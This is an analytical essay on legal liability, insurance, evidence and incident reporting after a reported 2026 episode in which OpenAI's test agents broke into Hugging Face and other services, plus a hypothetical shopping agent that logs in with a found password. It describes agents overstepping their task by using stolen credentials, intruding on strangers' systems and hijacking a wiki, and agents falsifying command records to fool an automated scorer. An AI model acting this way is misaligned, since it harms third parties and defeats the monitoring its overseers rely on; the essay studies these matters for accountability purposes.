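The law firm TLT surveyed 100 large UK retailers and found that 49% were investing in agents, while 45% said that responsibility was unclear. Only 15% thought their payment contracts were fit for purchases by agents, according to Particle.news' summary of the survey, *UK Data Watchdog Warns Agentic AI Shopping Could Arrive Within Five Years*.

Suppose a retailer in California rents an agent from a supplier and tells it to buy 500 kettles as cheaply as possible. One wholesaler shows its lowest prices only to account holders. The agent finds a password that a hotel company left in a public file, logs in as the hotel and orders the kettles. The wholesaler charges the hotel $20,000 and delivers to the retailer. The hotel then spends $180,000 finding out who got in and securing its systems.

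The hotel could recover the $20,000 more easily because the retailer has kettles that the hotel paid for. The law of unjust enrichment would normally make the retailer pay for them or give them back, even if it had been careful. To recover the $180,000, the hotel would probably have to prove negligence. It would also face the rule against recovering purely financial losses, and a court could reduce its award for comparative fault because the hotel left the password in public.

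A negligence claim would depend largely on the permissions the retailer gave the agent. The TechRadar article recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent buying kettles needs a browser and a way to pay, but it doesn't need to be able to log in with any password it finds. The retailer could have limited the agent to passwords from the company's own store and had an employee approve the first order from each new wholesaler. Both precautions are cheap compared with the hotel's loss. The hotel would have a good case if the retailer took neither, but a weak one if the retailer took both and the agent got round them through a flaw that nobody knew about.

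A warning from the supplier could affect how much responsibility a retailer bears for harm done by its agents. If the supplier had told customers a month earlier that agents sometimes used passwords they found, and had explained how to block this, a retailer that ignored the message would have known of the exact danger. If the supplier knew about the problem and kept quiet, the retailer would look less careless and could ask a court to make the supplier pay a share. A vague notice that agents may behave unexpectedly would help neither company much, because the retailer would not learn from it what to change.

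News of the July attack might also count as a warning, since OpenAI's agents had used exposed credentials. A court could reasonably expect a large retailer with a security team to have learned from it, but not a corner shop that relied on its supplier. The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design could make the developer pay in the corner shop's case.

The hotel and the retailer would next argue over what the agent had done, and the answer would depend on the logs. Lowenstein Sandler expects regulators, litigants and insurers to ask which system acted, under whose authority and with what permissions, and whether the business can reconstruct the events. A full log could show that the agent had bypassed a sensible block, but it could also show that the agent had used strangers' passwords twice before and that nobody at the retailer had looked.

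According to the TechRadar article, a business without such records may struggle to distinguish an unavoidable failure from negligence. That is true when it has to answer to a regulator, but less so in court, where the hotel has to prove that the retailer was careless and may lack evidence if the retailer kept no logs. The retailer would need the logs more if it tried to recover money from its supplier, because it would then have to prove that the supplier was at fault.

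Lowenstein Sandler also advises businesses to rehearse an incident in which they do not know at first that their own agent caused it. OpenAI was in that position on July 17, when it wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer.

### Contracts and insurance

As with Modal and its customer, the retailer's contract with its supplier affects which of the two companies finally bears the cost, but not what the hotel recovers. The important terms are the indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses) and the liability cap (the most a party has to pay under the contract). Suppose a court orders the retailer to pay the hotel the full $180,000, and the retailer pays its supplier $50,000 a year. The table shows who would bear the $180,000 under four invented contracts.

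| What the contract provides | Supplier's final cost | Retailer's final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about outsiders' claims, and the retailer cannot prove that the supplier was at fault | $0 | $180,000 |
| The supplier indemnifies the retailer, up to one year's fees | $50,000 | $130,000 |
| The supplier indemnifies the retailer without a cap | $180,000 | $0 |
| The retailer indemnifies the supplier against claims arising from its use of the agent | $0 | $180,000 |

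Under the last contract, the retailer would also have to reimburse the supplier if the hotel sued the supplier instead. The conditions of an indemnity matter as much as the amount. If the supplier promised to pay only when customers used its recommended settings, a retailer that had ignored the warning about passwords would lose the protection. An indemnity also protects the retailer only if the supplier can pay, because the retailer owes the hotel either way.

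Insurance could cover the part of the bill that the supplier does not, but the retailer would need to check what its policy covers. The policy might cover attacks on the retailer's own computers but not harm that its software does to someone else's. It might also exclude deliberate or criminal acts, and the insurer and the retailer could then disagree about whether a login that no employee intended was deliberate.

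Lowenstein Sandler discusses insurers only as one of the groups that will demand evidence, and does not address premiums or exclusions. An insurer setting a premium would want much the same figures that Lagos wants for directors, such as the permissions granted to an agent and the time needed to stop it.

### Agents built on downloadable models

In the kettle example, the hotel can find the retailer. Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping*, a newsletter published soon after OpenAI's admission, raises the harder case of an agent that someone runs anonymously online, using a Chinese "open-weight" model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. OpenAI eventually identified itself to Hugging Face, but an anonymous operator would have good reason to stay silent.

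A downloadable model does not cause this difficulty by itself. If the retailer had downloaded a model and built its own purchasing agent, the hotel could still sue the retailer. The retailer might even be worse off, because it would have chosen the safeguards itself and might have no supplier to share the cost.

When the operator is unknown, a victim in the United States can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a hosting company to identify its customer. This may fail if the host is abroad or kept no reliable records. Porcaro's proposal to make hosts liable along with users would help only if the victim could find the host.

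Free Systems expects victims who cannot identify the operator to pursue the model's developer instead. Under current law, the developer would be difficult to hold liable. It cannot see what strangers do with their copies of the model, it cannot shut those copies down as OpenAI shut down its research model, and an operator may have removed the safeguards. The claimant would have to focus on the decision to publish the model. The best argument would be that a developer that can never recall a model must test it more thoroughly before release. The claimant would also need to prove which model the agent had used, which could be impossible without the operator's records.

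European law offers a company in this position little more. AIhub notes that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in cases about AI. A new Product Liability Directive covers software in products sold from December 9, 2026, but only individuals can claim under it. It also exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity.

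Legislators could make developers liable for whatever others do with a published model. Free Systems warns that such pressure could make companies much less willing to release their most powerful models. That would also hurt victims, who can use these models to defend themselves. Hugging Face did so in July with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, apparently after the safeguards on a closed American model got in the way. Free Systems says it does not know how to weigh such benefits against the risks.

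Another approach would be to compensate victims as Britain does after hit-and-run accidents. The Motor Insurers' Bureau collects money from motor insurers and pays people injured by untraced drivers. A similar fund could pay the victims of untraced agents without anyone having to prove that a developer was careless. But developers, hosting companies or insurers would have to finance it, so careful companies would pay for harm done by operators who had hidden their identity.

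## What redress there has been and who holds the evidence

Hugging Face has known since July 20 that OpenAI's agents attacked it. It asked OpenAI for information and computing power, and worked with the company on the repairs. Anyone else who wants redress or wants to prove who was at fault depends largely on records that OpenAI holds.

### What Hugging Face asked for

Clement Delangue met OpenAI in San Francisco in the week of its admission and then published two of his requests on X. Pérez (2026), in *El CEO de HuggingFace pide «transparencia radical» a OpenAI*, reports that Delangue asked for "radical transparency" and wanted the traces of the agents' activity so that people could study what had happened. He also asked for better tools for defenders, and wanted OpenAI to give Hugging Face's community the best open and closed models and about $100 million worth of computing power.

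The second request reflected Hugging Face's difficulties in July. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the company's staff first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safeguards. The $100 million would have helped the platform's whole community, so it was not a claim for Hugging Face's own losses.

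When Delangue ruled out legal action on July 31, he also called cyberattacks "illegal" and said he did not want attacks on other companies to become normal, according to *IA descontrolada* (2026), an AFP story in La Nación.

OpenAI partly granted the first request. On July 28, a day after Hugging Face published a 23-page timeline, OpenAI published an update of seven bullet points. OpenAI showed some of the agents' messages at the Black Hat conference on August 5 and published its technical report three weeks later. Forlini noted that this report contained no code and none of the messages from the conference, whereas Hugging Face had published specific lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI gave outside investigators unredacted transcripts of the agents' work but did not publish them. It had some reason not to, because the transcripts probably contain working attack methods and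 other people's credentials.

There is no public sign that OpenAI agreed to the second request. The plan of action in OpenAI's report has parts on security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but none on compensation.

### The partnership and the sale to Nvidia

OpenAI and Hugging Face began exchanging evidence on July 20, when OpenAI told Hugging Face about the stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had found both the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the Organization 1 account the agents had used in its own investigation. The title of OpenAI's July 21 notice, which Representative Casar's office cites in an oversight letter, described the two companies as partners. OpenAI later contributed to Hugging Face's timeline.

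The companies have not published the terms of their partnership. Slabe wrote on August 28 that Hugging Face had not sued, but that a company in its position might have recovered its losses privately without outsiders knowing. The lawsuits reported since then were brought by a public interest law group in September and the state of California in November, so it appears that Hugging Face still has not sued.

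Slabe explained Hugging Face's restraint by its dependence on larger companies, but its incentives may have changed since he wrote. 李's *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face* links to reports that Hugging Face was looking for a buyer in late August, at a valuation that might exceed $13 billion, and that Nvidia planned to buy it by early September. A subsidiary of Nvidia would have less to fear from OpenAI. But Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and has invested in it, so it has its own reasons to avoid a lawsuit. The cost of rebuilding some servers is also small compared with $13 billion, and a public fight over how badly the platform had failed could worry a buyer before the sale closes.

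On balance, the sale makes a lawsuit less likely. It would not rule one out, because a company normally keeps its legal claims when its shares change hands. California law generally allows at least two years for a claim of this kind, so Hugging Face could still sue under a new owner unless it has already settled.

### The smaller parties

OpenAI has said much less about redress for the others. In its July 28 update, it promised to notify the owners of the four services on which its agents had entered accounts. Account holders might therefore learn of the intrusions only if the services told them. OpenAI also arranged to preserve and then remove the files its agents had left in public view at Organization 1. JFrog received reports of the flaws in Artifactory and help testing the fixes.

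These steps were useful, and an account holder may gain more from a prompt warning than from a small payment. But OpenAI has not announced any compensation for Modal's customer or the user of Organization 1. The Hugging Face users whose private datasets the agents read are in a similar position, and they had no part in the partnership. OpenAI and Hugging Face could not give up those users' claims in a settlement. But the users would need evidence from both companies to pursue their claims, and neither company has much reason to help them.

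### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Wijk and colleagues conducted the only detailed outside examination of OpenAI's records, counting the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and the 700 that joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. They planned to spend two days at its offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol worth about $400,000 for the analysis.

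The extra days gave the investigators a much larger set of transcripts. At first they had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. To check whether important transcripts were missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and checked whether their collection included the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

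That is good evidence that OpenAI did not hold back many relevant transcripts from the days of the attack. But the investigators were comparing one set of OpenAI's records with another, and they could not search its systems directly or question the research model. Comparing OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's records of the intrusion would be a more independent check.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the descriptions of what particular agents were thinking, because the investigators could check the counts against the message board.

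Forlini said the investigation covered July 7 to 13, while the heading of the investigators' report gives June 26 to July 13. According to the report, OpenAI set the longer period, but virtually all the data came from July 7 or later. One exception was a transcript OpenAI supplied at the investigators' request, from the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator access to Artifactory, on June 26. The transcript shows that agents were already using a message board.

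The longer period includes the two decisions that matter most to a negligence claim, letting the test continue on June 27 and restarting the tests on July 7. The investigators did not assess either decision, because their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions about the models, the agents' instructions and behaviour, and the test. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

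OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms of their work. The investigators state that they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. One of these concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. A claimant would want to see that passage, given what OpenAI has admitted about rewarding bad behaviour in training. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators corrected it and changed its emphasis and tone.

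Even so, their report contains facts that OpenAI's does not. The investigators say the agents were instructed to use only the assigned flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method. This supports OpenAI's claim that its agents went beyond their task, but it does not establish whether the instructions mentioned other people's computers.

### Who holds which records

| Evidence | Who holds it | What outsiders are known to have seen |
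|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300. |
| The message board from July 8 | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues received about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. |
| The message board before July 6 | OpenAI, if it survives | One agent's transcript describes it. |
| Staff messages and approvals from June 27 and July 7 | OpenAI | Nothing |
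| The research model | OpenAI, in restricted storage | Nothing directly |
| Traces of the intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its published timeline |

The earlier message board may not be lost, although OpenAI told the investigators that rebuilding Artifactory had erased it. OpenAI wrote in its own report that it preserved the compromised copy's storage when taking that copy offline. If the messages are in that storage, they could show what the June 27 responders would have seen had they read the board.

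OpenAI's lawyers might try to withhold some of the later analysis. The company's report describes CrowdStrike, a security company, as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel", and American law often protects work that experts do to help lawyers prepare for litigation. But in the *Capital One* data breach case (2020), a federal court ordered the bank to hand over an investigator's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even if it had not expected a lawsuit. OpenAI's original logs and emails would not become protected merely because its lawyers had collected them.

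Fifteen Republican state attorneys general have told OpenAI to preserve its evidence, according to Park, a writer for the news site Forkast. The demand does not give them the documents, but if OpenAI later destroyed any, it would find that much harder to explain in court.

### Gaps in OpenAI's account

On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI, citing new reporting and research suggesting that the company may have limited the independent audit and that its agents' operation was broader than it had acknowledged. The first concern is partly documented, since the investigators listed the limits on their work. Other researchers' findings support the second.

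In September the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts on May 13 and used them to send malformed files to the company's servers. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, describes this as a search for vulnerabilities. 李 reports that two outside experts, one of them at the security company SentinelOne, reviewed the findings and thought they fitted the known behaviour of OpenAI's agents.

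OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 incident and had told Hugging Face privately about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found. Both statements can be true, but OpenAI's public report described a search for a file, not the probing of a server. 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026) adds that neither the researchers nor OpenAI found a link to the July attack. Wiedermann-Moeller believes OpenAI could have prevented that attack if it had noticed the probing in May. The probing would have been a more specific warning than notes in Artifactory, because it involved the same company and a similar method.

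Other OpenAI agents had turned a German wiki into a message board. OpenAI officials knew about it for weeks before researchers made it public on September 4, according to two people quoted in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Four people said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look at such activity more widely, but that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It also argued that the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and so did not belong in a report on it.

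This is a fair reason to leave the wiki out of a technical account of the July attack, but a poor reason not to disclose it elsewhere. The unwanted edits to the wiki help show whether the July behaviour was as rare as OpenAI suggested, and the moderators had been dealing with them without being told whose agents were making them. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* says OpenAI has also admitted since the July attack that its agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and that they broke into a non-public Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

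Some of the gaps may come from ignorance rather than concealment. 凤凰网 reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's staff did not realise their own agents were behind the activity at RubyGems until the safety group Nightingale Collective found it. OpenAI had the best records of what its agents did, but outsiders searching the public internet found things it had missed. A full account therefore requires both that OpenAI be honest and that someone search its records for incidents nobody has reported.

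### The dismissed researchers

Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a four-page letter that the three published on October 8. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

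OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the details or linked the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

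Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she lost hers because she had accessed an executive's email. According to her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

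Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which side is right. A company may dismiss a safety researcher who mishandles confidential information, and the reason Wang reports has nothing to do with the audit. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee over his dealings with auditors it had invited. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, that could make the next audit less informative, because METR and Redwood Research learned much of what they knew about the data by talking to nine OpenAI researchers, and employees who don't know where the limits are may prefer to say nothing.

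The dismissals could also help claimants. Korbak and Balesni know how OpenAI conducted its investigation, and a court can order former employees to testify even if they have signed confidentiality agreements.

### Whether the law required a report

Slabe's point that state law arguably required no report of the attack comes from Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published on July 24, they examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois. All three laws require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" and define them by the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, so they do not cover stolen data and credentials.

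The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer. It has three conditions:

- the model must use deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring;
- this must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour;
- the incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the first condition was met, because nobody had yet reported whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. The second was arguably met, since ExploitGym tests hacking and not deception. They expected the third to be the hardest to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody, did limited financial damage and fell far short of the mass harm the laws are meant to address.

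The August reports make the first condition easier to satisfy. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents ran one command but falsified the record to show another. In the cases they saw, however, the deception was aimed at the test's automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff. A regulator would have to decide whether the scorer was part of the company's "monitoring". The attack also looks more alarming now that the public knows hundreds of agents organised it together, but it is still doubtful that it meets the third condition.

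The changed answer illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main criticism. A report is supposed to help the authorities find out what happened, but under these laws a company doesn't have to send one unless the facts already show deception and increased risk. The report also needs to contain little more than a date and a short summary. Even if the laws had required OpenAI to report, it would not have had to explain why its staff let the test continue on June 27.

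OpenAI also disclosed the events to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

### Private settlement and public accountability

The companies cooperated quickly. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence in a day, and OpenAI published its main report 36 days after admitting its part. In a lawsuit, the two sides might not have exchanged documents for months, and their lawyers might have stopped the engineers from talking to each other. JFrog could begin repairing flaws that put its other customers at risk before anyone had decided who was to blame. OpenAI also released more information than state law arguably required. However, Arnold and Llerena note that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that disclose face more scrutiny than those that don't.

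But private cooperation mainly helped the parties who took part in it. Hugging Face could meet OpenAI and ask for what it wanted, while the owner of a private dataset could not. OpenAI also chose the period for the outside investigation, agreed on its questions, supplied the records, and decided which non-public facts the investigators could publish. The investigators' findings about the agents are still valuable, and some embarrass OpenAI. The arrangement worked much less well for questions about OpenAI's managers, the questions that would decide a negligence claim.

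Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* that the incident should end the belief that voluntary initiatives can replace government action. In a comment LawAI published about a panel discussion of such incidents, Arnold said voluntary reports had proven insufficient and called for mandatory ones. The case for mandatory reporting does not depend on OpenAI having acted in bad faith, because even a sincere company will find it easier to investigate its software than its executives.

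Lawsuits and subpoenas can force OpenAI to produce documents, but the public may not see them. Courts often let companies keep commercial information confidential, and most civil cases settle before trial. A regulator that could demand records and had to publish its findings would inform the public more reliably.

Companies could still settle their losses privately under such a system. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a developer busy containing an incident could send a simple notice first and the full report later. A legislature could add a duty to tell every affected account holder directly, which would give smaller parties a chance to make their own claims. Had this system existed in July, an official investigator could have asked OpenAI for the file on the June 27 alert and the approval for the July 7 restart. The METR and Redwood investigation had no authority to examine either.
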